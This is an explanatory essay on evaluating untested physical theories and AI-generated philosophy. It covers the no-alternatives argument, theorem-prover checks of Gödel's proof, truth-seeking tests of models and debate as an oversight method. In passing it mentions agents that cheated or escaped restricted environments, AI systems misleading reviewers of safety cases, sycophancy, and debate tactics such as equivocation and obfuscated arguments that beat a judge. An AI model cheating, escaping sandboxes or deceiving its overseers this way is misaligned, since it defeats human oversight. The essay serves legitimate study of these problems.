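Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger put the no-alternatives argument into probabilistic form in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). In simplified notation, T means that the theory is right about the observations in its domain, including future ones. F means that a serious search has found no alternative, and Y is the number of alternatives that exist, found or not. The argument assumes that nobody knows Y in advance, that T and F become less likely as Y grows, and that F affects the chance of T only through what it reveals about Y. Then

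P(T | F) = Σ P(T | Y = k) P(F | Y = k) P(Y = k) ÷ Σ P(F | Y = k) P(Y = k),

where both sums run over k, and this is greater than P(T). A failed search therefore supports the theory, but the theorem doesn't fix how much.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory has one possible rival and an 80% chance that it has 19. Suppose also that exactly one of the possible theories is right and that each is equally likely to be. Before any search for rivals, the chance that the theory is right is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/20 = 14%. The table shows how a search changes this.

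| Quality of the search | Chance of finding nothing if there is one rival | Chance of finding nothing if there are 19 | Chance the theory is right if the search finds nothing | Chance the theory is right if it finds a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 95% | 90% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Thorough | 40% | 1% | 46% | 11% |

George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked this way of supporting theories in *Defend the integrity of physics* (*Nature*, 2014). They argue that we cannot know there are no alternatives, since we may not have found them yet. The probabilistic argument allows for undiscovered alternatives, because it needs only a change in probability. But the poor search in the table hardly changes the probability, and nobody has measured how good physicists' searches for a theory of quantum gravity have been.

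Their doubt about the premise is harder to answer. Gravity may be so different from the other forces that no single theory has to cover them all. The example ignored this possibility by assuming that one of the candidates is right. If there is a 50% chance that none is, and the search cannot reveal this, every figure in the last two columns halves.

Ellis and Silk also recall elegant theories that experiments refuted, including the simplest grand unified theory, based on the group SU(5). A fair track record should include such failures as well as successes such as the Higgs boson. Ellis and Silk would ask a theory's supporters what observation would persuade them to abandon it, and would not call the theory scientific if the answer is "none".

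Carlo Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, objects mainly to Dawid's word "confirmation". Philosophers can use it for any increase in probability, even from 14% to 14.4%, but most people take it to mean that a theory is established. Rovelli accepts that physicists have always used such arguments to decide what to work on. F can also be disputed. Physicists who work on loop quantum gravity consider it an alternative to string theory, but many string theorists disagree because it doesn't unify gravity with the other forces.

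### When AI can produce theories cheaply

Dawid's book predates AI systems that could generate and check large numbers of consistent theories. Neither Dawid nor the critics have reported how such systems would affect each argument, so any claim about those effects is an inference from the argument's structure.

AI agents could strengthen the no-alternatives argument or show that its premise is false. If they searched widely and still found no rival, the "thorough" row of the table would apply, and the theory would gain much more support than it does from a human search. If they found a dozen consistent rivals, physicists could no longer say that there was no alternative, and they would need a reason other than consistency to prefer one of the theories.

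The number of attempts would be a poor measure of how thorough the search was. Chandra and colleagues infer from their benchmark that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A thousand agents trained on the same papers may all try variations on string theory and overlook the same possibilities, just as AI referees can miss the same errors.

The track-record argument supports an untested theory by pointing to the success of earlier ones. It would give weaker support to a new AI-generated theory, because people had criticised and developed the earlier theories for years. Nobody knows the success rate of AI-generated theories that haven't been through that process. Physicists could estimate it by having AI systems propose theories in areas where experiments are possible, and counting how many fail.

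AI generation would weaken the argument from unexpected explanation most. Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 theories, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally explaining some fact it was not designed to explain. About ten will, and a paper about one of the ten could look impressive if it didn't mention the other 9,990. The system may also have used the "unexpected" fact during its search, since that fact was probably in its training data. A reviewer would need to know how many candidates the system tried and which facts it used to choose between them.

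### More papers, but no breakthrough led by AI

AI agents can already do most of the calculations that a new theory requires. Chandra and colleagues' best agent solved all but one of their research problems, but they observe that no agent has made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. They suggest this is because a physicist has to construct a theory, choose a good question about it, and turn that question into something that can be calculated before doing any calculation. Their benchmark tests only the calculation.

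Chandra and colleagues observe that current agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, whereas a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is equally interesting. Agents also seem to lack physicists' "taste", because when asked to propose new problems, they concentrate on details that people may find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues base these observations on their own experience and conversations, and acknowledge that they cannot quantify them.

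Kagan-Kans offers a different explanation, that physics depends on experiments and its biggest questions are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help. The Yang–Mills proof fits both explanations, because the prize problem already specified what OpenAI's model had to prove and checking the answer required no experiment. Even so, physicists had to work out which formal theorem would count as a solution.

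Faster calculation has produced what Kagan-Kans calls an "explosion of new papers". One physicist reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced in 10 hours the core of a PhD thesis that originally took a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Chandra and colleagues explain that researchers can often get a new result by changing the parameters of an existing calculation, and that some publish such results as "incremental papers". AI agents are well suited to this work. We would learn more about what a theory of quantum gravity implies from a hundred correct papers of this kind, but they would not make the theory more likely to be true.

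Particle theorists have proposed organising their field to deal with these changes. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) respond to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. They note that experimental collaborations have around a thousand members, while a theory group may have only a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a few students. They base their proposal on USQCD, an organisation that US physicists formed to share computing for simulations of the strong force while leaving members free to choose their own research.

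The new organisation would provide computing power and access to the best models, and could train models on data from many groups. It would build shared benchmarks to test which models theorists can trust for which tasks. Members would pool records of how agents work on problems, including their prompts, code, failures and the corrections people made. Fleming and colleagues also want more human oversight, citing agents that have cheated or broken out of restricted environments.

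The pooled records, which the blueprint proposes for improving agents, could be especially useful for judging untested theories. The no-alternatives argument and the argument from unexpected explanation depend on how widely agents searched for alternatives and how many candidates they discarded, and the records would show both. The benchmarks would help less. Fleming and colleagues call formal theory a natural testing ground for autonomous AI scientists because people can generate and validate its data without physical experiments, but for the same reason success there would not be evidence about nature.

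### What a reviewer can say

Douglas and colleagues argue that a result like OpenAI's should come with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. Reviewers of an untested theory can provide the same kind of explanation by matching each conclusion to its evidence.

| What the reviewer has found | What they can say | What they cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| A valid proof that the theory exists, with a suitable formal statement | The mathematics is consistent in the sense the axioms define | Nature uses this theory |
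| The theory reproduces general relativity and quantum mechanics where people have tested them | It agrees with those tests | It is better supported than a rival that also agrees |
| A documented search found no rival | Nobody has found a rival by these methods | No rival exists |
| The theory explains a fact that played no part in its construction or selection | This counts in its favour, given how many candidates the authors tried | The explanation confirms the theory as an experiment would |

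The reviewer should also ask the authors which observation would count against the theory, and whether anyone could make it with present instruments, planned ones or only in principle. If the authors cannot name one, the reviewer can still recommend the paper as mathematics, or as a way of exploring what a theory of quantum gravity might look like. The review should then say that there is no experimental evidence for the theory and no known way to obtain such evidence.

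It is best to give an overall probability that the theory is true only alongside the assumptions behind it, because two reviewers can agree about every calculation in the paper and still reach different probabilities. In the example above, a moderate search raised the chance to 24%, but a reviewer who started with a 5% chance that there was only one rival, instead of 20%, would have reached only 11%.

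## Checking a philosophical argument

Most philosophical claims will never meet an experiment, but a reviewer can still find many of the mistakes in an argument for one. A thorough check has seven steps:

1. Restate the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion.
2. Test whether the conclusion follows from the premises.
3. Ask which premise an informed opponent would deny.
4. Look for counterexamples to that premise.
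5. Check that each important term keeps one meaning.
6. Check the sources.
7. Search for earlier replies.

Suppose an AI-generated paper defends the claim that people could survive teleportation. The teleporter scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new atoms. Restated, the argument is:

1. People survive the replacement of nearly all their atoms over a lifetime.
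2. Teleportation replaces all of a traveller's atoms.
3. Therefore the traveller survives teleportation.

One way to test validity is to look for an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. People survive the replacement of all their red blood cells over a few months. A machine that drained someone's blood and refilled the body an hour later would also replace all their red blood cells, but the person would be dead. The argument is therefore invalid as it stands. The author probably has in mind a further premise, that only the arrangement of the atoms matters. Adding it gives a valid argument:

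1. Anyone with exactly the traveller's physical structure, memories and character is the same person as the traveller.
2. Teleportation produces someone like that at the destination.
3. Therefore the person who arrives is the same person as the traveller.

The lifelong replacement of atoms is now only evidence for the first premise, the one an informed opponent would deny. A living body keeps working while it replaces its atoms, so this replacement fits equally well with the view that people survive only as long as their body or brain keeps working.

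The argument also faces a well-known counterexample, in which the teleporter makes the copy but fails to destroy the original. Two people now have the traveller's structure, memories and character, so the first premise implies that each is the same person as the traveller, and therefore the same person as the other. But one can fall asleep while the other stays awake, so they cannot be the same person. One possible reply is that the premise applies only when there is a single candidate. In that case, whether the traveller survives depends on whether another machine has made a second copy somewhere else, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

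The phrase "the same person" also needs checking, because it can mean "exactly alike" or "one and the same". On the first reading, the premise is trivially true, but no opponent ever disputed the conclusion. On the second, the conclusion is interesting, but the premise is controversial. A reviewer can catch a shift between the two meanings by replacing the phrase with each definition in turn and rereading the argument.

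Suppose the paper cites Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for the claim that the traveller survives. The book actually argues that identity is not what matters, and that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival. Worse, some citations are invented. *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson, 2026) describes a dispute over a 2025 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. A critic reported that the article contained invented citations, and others that did not support its claims, which the reviewers and editors had missed. The editor of *Bioethics*, which published the criticism, wrote that its publisher's automated reference check would have stopped the article before review. Such a check can find citations to works that don't exist, but someone still has to read the real works to see whether they support the paper's claims.

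A search for earlier replies would show that Bernard Williams raised the problem of duplicates in the 1950s, and that philosophers have argued about the single-candidate repair ever since. AI models can help with this search. *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a 2024 pilot study by Noichl, used GPT-4o to extract 6,059 positions and named arguments from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The resulting map placed papers on the same topic near one another and separated those that took opposite sides, so a reader could see where an argument already had opponents.

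The reviewer can now report that the original argument is invalid, that adding a premise makes it valid, and that this premise has a known counterexample. None of these findings depends on the reviewer's opinion about teleportation.

### Gödel's argument by computer

Once someone has written an argument in formal logic, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows. The best-known example in philosophy is Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, from notes dated 1970. It relies on an undefined notion of a "positive" property and makes five assumptions:

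- For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
- Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The first result is that every positive property is possible, meaning that something could have it. An impossible property necessarily implies every other property, because nothing could have the impossible property while lacking the other. If an impossible property were positive, every property and its opposite would therefore be positive, which the first assumption rules out. It follows that a God-like being is possible. The rest of the argument is meant to show that if such a being is possible, it must exist.

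Starting in 2013, the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave versions of Gödel's ontological argument for the existence of God to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. One of them, LEO-II, found that Gödel's original assumptions contradict each other.

The fault lies in how Gödel defined an essence. In the original notes, an essence of a thing is any property that necessarily implies all the thing's properties. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself, so nothing could have it. This contradicts Gödel's assumption that necessary existence is a positive property,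 because positive properties are possible.

The logician Dana Scott had circulated a version with one extra condition, that a thing must have any property that counts as its essence. This condition removes the contradiction. The provers verified that Scott's assumptions imply that a God-like being necessarily exists, and another program confirmed that the assumptions are consistent.

An atheist can accept all of this and reject one of the assumptions. Scott's version gives a reason to do so, because it implies that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. The God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains. Its essence implies all its properties, and something with that essence exists in every possible situation, so it rains in every possible situation. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out this consequence in 1987, and the provers confirmed it.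 Most philosophers think some things could have been otherwise, so for them the valid proof is evidence against its premises. C. Anthony Anderson and others have proposed assumptions that avoid the problem, and people have to judge whether these are plausible.

If an argument is valid, the chance that its conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If someone gives each of five premises a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion must have at least a 75% chance of being true. If each premise has a 20% chance of being false, the sum reaches 100% and the argument puts no limit on doubt about the conclusion. People have to estimate these percentages by judging the premises, because a theorem prover can't supply them.

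### Why a panel of experts settles little

Philosophers disagree about many of the premises that matter most. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers. On teleportation, 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies, and 35% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. In ethics, 37% favoured virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% favoured deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% favoured consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Some respondents chose more than one.

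Agreement with a panel is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is right. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, is an example. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In the survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only the closed one. Suppose an editor picks three referees at random from the philosophers who took a side, and accepts a paper if most of them share its conclusion. A paper arguing for both boxes would pass about 59% of the time, and one arguing for only the closed box about 41%, however good their arguments were.

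In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman concludes from this history that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths", and that it matters who expresses an idea and how. One reply on the same page is that questions tend to stop counting as philosophical once people settle them, as happened with the question of whether matter consists of atoms. Another reply is that philosophers do accumulate results about which arguments fail and why, even when they cannot agree on which theory is right. Such results are easier to check, as the teleportation argument illustrates.

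Philosophers agree more about the quality of arguments than about which conclusions are true. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection. An editor will therefore learn more by asking referees whether an objection to a stated premise works than whether they accept the conclusion.

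### Blind tests of AI philosophy

Referees may also judge an argument differently if they know that an AI system wrote it, so some researchers have hidden the source. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, then showed experts on Dennett five answers to each question, four of them from the model. The experts picked out Dennett's answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test measured how closely the model's short answers resembled Dennett's, so a model could pass it without any good new ideas, or fail it despite producing an excellent new argument.

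Later tests have measured whether readers agree with AI-generated reasoning as well as whether they can recognise it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They identified the source correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and did not agree with one kind more than the other overall.

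The closest evidence on expert judgement comes from law. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers to 40 questions about contracts without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers above those of other professors. The answers were meant for tutoring students, which mostly requires explaining accepted law clearly, so the result may not carry over to original research.

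Philosophers are now judging longer work. The *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays generated mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The results will show how good the best entries seem to leading philosophers, but not whether the judges would prefer them to human-written essays in a blind test, because the competition has no human-written essays for comparison.

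The prediction market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposes a test that includes such a comparison. Each judge ranks an AI-generated idea against three ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that are new to the judge. Judges rank the ideas by how impressive they are, which does not establish whether they are correct.

### Testing a model's habits of reasoning

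If experts can't agree on the right answers, researchers can test whether a model reasons in ways that usually lead to error. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, starts from the view that models can do mathematics but can't yet do good philosophy. Its main research post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it acquired in training.

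The post gives the hypothetical example of a model in 1543 that is trained on church texts and asked about Copernicus. If the model denies that the Earth goes round the Sun because the Pope denies it, it may be honest, but it isn't seeking the truth. A truth-seeking model would treat astronomical observations as better evidence than the Pope's opinion.

This definition is hard to test directly, so the researchers identified seven ways of failing to seek the truth and looked for a measure of each. The first row of the table covers three of them.

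| Failure | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion, avoiding unwelcome answers, repeating common wisdom | An AI judge that uses a form of debate scored answers to hard conceptual questions | The scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's starting belief predicts how its reasoning will change that belief | Models with more bias did worse at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers |
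| Sycophancy during reasoning | Performance when the user supports a wrong answer that is easy to defend | Performance fell |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from answers to other questions | More predictable models had higher user ratings |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict outside information, such as search results | The measure failed, with no correlation with user ratings |

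The test for confirmation bias can be run without knowing which claims are true. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of many claims and then reasons about them. Some probabilities should rise and others fall, but the average should stay at 70%, because a predictable rise would mean the initial probabilities were too low. If claims that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and claims that start at 30% end at 20%, the reasoning is mostly reinforcing the model's initial leanings. A model can pass this test and still be wrong, since its initial probabilities can be badly mistaken even if it revises them without bias.

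The evidence for the other measures is mixed. The researchers compare the AI judge's correlation to the agreement between two panels of reviewers at a machine-learning conference, but they give the panels' figure as 5.8, which must be a misprint because a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also don't know whether the judge would stay accurate if developers trained a model to get high scores from it. They checked the consistency measure against models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Users' preferences are a poor substitute for ground truth in philosophy, where the popular answer may be wrong. A model with a consistent but false philosophy would also be easy to predict.

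The researchers then trained models on some of the measures and tested them on others. About half the time, the training made no difference or made the results worse, and none of the set-ups in this comparison improved forecasting accuracy. They also varied the general instructions given to about ten models. Instructions that improved forecasting did not tend to improve reviews of academic papers (the correlation between the two was zero). These results suggest that truth-seeking is a loose collection of habits, so a good score on one measure is weak evidence of good scores on the others.

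Some interventions helped with particular habits. In one, the researchers listed the considerations in a human-written discussion and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. The model was not penalized for raising other points or reaching a different conclusion, so the human discussion did not have to be right. The training made the model much better at raising considerations but did not obviously improve its judgement. Such a model would be useful for finding objections and earlier replies, but a person would still have to decide which objections succeed.

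Another intervention, which rewarded accurate probabilities on forecasting questions, improved forecasting. Combining the two methods worked poorly. The researchers describe the study as groundwork and warn against treating it as conclusive. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes the software they released so that others can repeat the tests on newer models.

### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

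Readers who can't reliably test an argument often consider who wrote it. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers behind the Dennett study, thinks they are right to. Quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but argues that readers need "evidence about evidence" because they have limited time and often lack the expertise to check every detail. An expert's decision to write a text is evidence that it deserves attention. Schwitzgebel doubts that an expert's approval of an AI-generated text provides the same evidence, because people accept approximate wording that they would never have chosen themselves. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks journals should reject AI-written papers, though not every use of AI in philosophy.

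A commenter on the same page says they used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth working through, but when the passage is by Claude, they no longer know whether there is anything to understand. A reviewer can ask the person who submitted the paper to restate such a passage as premises and a conclusion. If they can't, the paper has not yet made that part of its argument.

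Other commenters question whether the view supports a ban. Dale Miller says publication in the journal *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that the author's identity adds little. Another commenter replies that published papers vary a lot, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but objects that nobody can verify who chose them, so a ban would depend on authors' honesty and editors' hunches. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees to send the editor examples of suspicious passages rather than use AI detectors, because the detectors' accuracy is questionable and using them may breach confidentiality.

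Eva, Hadsell and Huitt defend the opposite policy in *Publishing Robots*. They imagine a philosopher, Bob, who writes an excellent paper while asleep. Most people would say that a journal should publish it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy and the paper is excellent however it was produced. By the same reasoning, journals should consider an excellent AI-generated paper. The example works less well for papers whose quality is in doubt, because it stipulates that Bob's paper is excellent, whereas Schwitzgebel's evidence is supposed to help when we don't know whether a paper is good.

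Their practical proposal partly addresses this concern. At least one human sponsor would have to review each AI-generated paper, check its citations and vouch for it before submission. Journals would also limit the number of these papers, for example by allowing each philosopher to sponsor one a year. This limit gives sponsors a reason to choose carefully, so their choice gives editors some of the evidence they would otherwise get from authorship. The sponsor must do more than read and approve the paper, or Schwitzgebel's objection about nodding along applies to the sponsor too. An editor could ask the sponsor to submit a record of the seven steps with the paper.

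Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that philosophers disagree even about what counts as "merit". Some think that ethics discovers moral truths, in which case a good argument is all that matters. Others think that moral claims express commitments, or that philosophy has to involve the person who does it, as Socrates and Kierkegaard believed. Loi therefore wants authors to document how they used AI, so that each tradition can judge the work by its own standards. Loi also expects authors to disclose least about their most important papers, where admitting AI use could harm them most. This documentation can help readers decide how much the author contributed, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is valid or its premises are true.

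### Recognising good philosophical reasoning

A more ambitious approach would be to establish which ways of reasoning are reliable in philosophy and then trust an AI system that uses them. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to do this. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which a proof can end, a philosophical dispute may continue through any number of arguments and replies. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can always revise its output. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final.

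Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning to do both differently. A developer could train a model to imitate the evaluations and then search for arguments that score well. But there are few examples of how philosophers come up with ideas, and the changes in their thinking are hidden. A model that imitated only the evaluations might gradually diverge from the conclusions people would have reached, and nobody would have an independent way to notice. One suggestion in the comments on Dai's post is to build many models of philosophical reasoning and see whether they converge. The reply is that they might all fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought to test.

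Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful that training can copy how people have made progress. People have often discovered truths that nobody knew beforehand, and Hubinger lists four ways in which they did it:

- They tested ideas against outcomes.
- They reviewed one another's work.
- They used markets, which can reward a good idea before anyone has seen the result.
- They worked in good faith on problems they cared about, and shared their successes and failures.

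Hubinger doubts that peer review deserves much credit, since the replication crisis showed that researchers can learn to satisfy reviewers without finding the truth. Hubinger finds good-faith work more promising. In AI, this would mean letting a model think about a problem for a long time and then training it on what it learned. One objection is that philosophy would have to rely mainly on this method, because outcomes and markets offer little help there, and the method requires a model that is already honest and reasonably good at philosophy. Developers would need some way of telling whether it is.

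Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests two ways around this. First, because people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, philosophers could select AI systems slightly better than themselves, those systems could select better ones, and so on. This might fail if an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian reason equally well and still disagree. The second, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train systems to follow different rules of reasoning, find out which rules work best on questions with known answers, and apply those rules to philosophy.

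The truth-seeking experiments are discouraging for Shulman's plan, because instructions that helped with forecasting did not help with reviewing papers, and philosophy is even less like forecasting than reviewing is. But the experiments varied only the instructions, and the plan is for much more capable systems. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a perhaps 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that answer important moral questions correctly.

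### When a mistake gives no warning

Some philosophical arguments, including many in alignment research, have practical consequences. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people must evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, without useful experiments or formal methods. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

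Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking that part. The conceptual part includes identifying new kinds of threat and judging whether a safety case, an argument that a system is safe to use, has overlooked one. When a flawed idea about making models more capable leads to a failed training run, the developers notice and try again, but a flawed argument in a safety case may go unnoticed until the system causes serious harm, and they may not get a second chance.

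Reviewers of human work can usually assume that their colleagues are trying to get things right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective relies partly on the story and partly on the belief that the suspect couldn't have invented it. If the suspect were far more intelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence. Reviewers of AI-generated alignment research therefore need evidence about the system as well as its arguments. They can get some by studying how the system behaves on similar questions that people can check.

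In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter raises a familiar problem with AI referees. A person can usually check a fault the model reports but has nothing specific to check when it reports none. Carlsmith replies that other kinds of research have the same problem, so companies will have commercial reasons to work on it. This is somewhat reassuring about the methods, but a company can find and fix a bad product design far more easily than a threat it has overlooked.

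Carlsmith suggests testing reviewers by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and choosing people who cannot find them unaided. Researchers would then see whether AI assistance, including debate between models, helps those people find the mistakes. In the teleportation argument, the planted mistake could be a shift in the meaning of "the same person". Whoever planted it would know where it was, so the reviewers' answers could be scored even though philosophers disagree about teleportation. The researchers should also include sound arguments to count false alarms, as they would when planting errors in proofs.

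## Debate between AI systems: the rules and what has been proved

A reader who cannot find a mistake in an argument may still recognise it when someone points it out. Debate relies on this. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a less capable judge decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The basic protocol has five steps:

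1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, so neither system can gain by ignoring the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training both systems to win should teach them to tell the truth. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend one it has reason to think is wrong.

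A debate covers one line of argument instead of every relevant consideration. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Alice would have given up on Alaska.

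### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat the process with that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
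|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 in 9 to 12, 1 in 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 in 9 to 10, 1 in 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 1 for the number 9, 0 for 10 | 9 |

Alice's two counts must add up to the previous count, so if that count is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The dispute ends with the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can reject because 9 = 3 × 3. The judge has checked four additions and one number instead of all 16 numbers. The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. For the primes up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, the judge checks 20 additions and one number instead of all 1,048,576.

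Irving and colleagues imagine the same process applied to a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice cannot reject the earlier theorem, because by calling Lemma 23.8 the first mistake she accepted everything before it. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, whose logic the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, since people may be bad at checking statements about things they don't understand.

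### What a perfect debate could settle

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the evidence that a number has a factor below 1,000 is the factor itself.

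PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, an algorithm can count the primes up to 2ⁿ by testing the numbers one at a time and storing only the running total, but the number of tests doubles whenever n grows by 1.

To see what debate adds, replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm.

| Set-up | When the answer is "yes" | Questions it can settle |
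|---|---|---|
| One system offers evidence | Some piece of evidence satisfies the judge | NP |
| Alice makes a statement and Bob replies | Alice has a statement that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies | A larger class, which includes NP |
| The two alternate for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning statement at every turn, whatever Bob has replied | PSPACE |

The last row is the main theorem of Irving and colleagues. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE question can take the form of a game like this. The theorem makes several assumptions:

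- Both systems play perfectly, however much computation that requires.
- The judge applies the agreed procedure without mistakes.
- The judge can read every statement, and the number of statements stays polynomial.
- The question has a definite answer, which the judge's procedure can recognise at the end of a perfectly played game.

A developer would also have to find the perfect strategies by training, and the theorem doesn't address whether training can do this. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

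### Cross-examination

A debater can avoid losing by using a word in two senses. *Writeup*, a 2019 report on debate research at OpenAI, illustrates this with another count of primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second count, she can say that the range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If Bob objects that she has counted 5 twice, she can say that the range starts after 5.

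Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the time of the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says the range starts after 5, Bob can dispute the second count. If its answers vary, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. The same kind of question would expose a shift in the meaning of "the same person" in an argument about teleportation.

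In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions for which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. The judge could not read evidence that long, but Bob can ask saved copies of Alice about small parts of it and expose any inconsistency. This result still assumes unlimited computing power. *Writeup* also warns that cross-examination could make training unstable, because it gives a system an incentive to be unpredictable to some copies of itself while coordinating with others.

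### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Real systems have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls a wrong argument "obfuscated" when neither side can feasibly find the mistake.

Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes. A computer can quickly establish that N is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the two factors. Alice claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of them does, but working out which would be a step towards factorising N. If Bob could do this every time Alice divided a range, Bob could find a factor.

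Bob therefore has to guess. If each guess has an even chance of being right, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of still following the false claim after 20 guesses. The debate will almost certainly end with a number that doesn't divide N, and the judge will declare Alice the winner.

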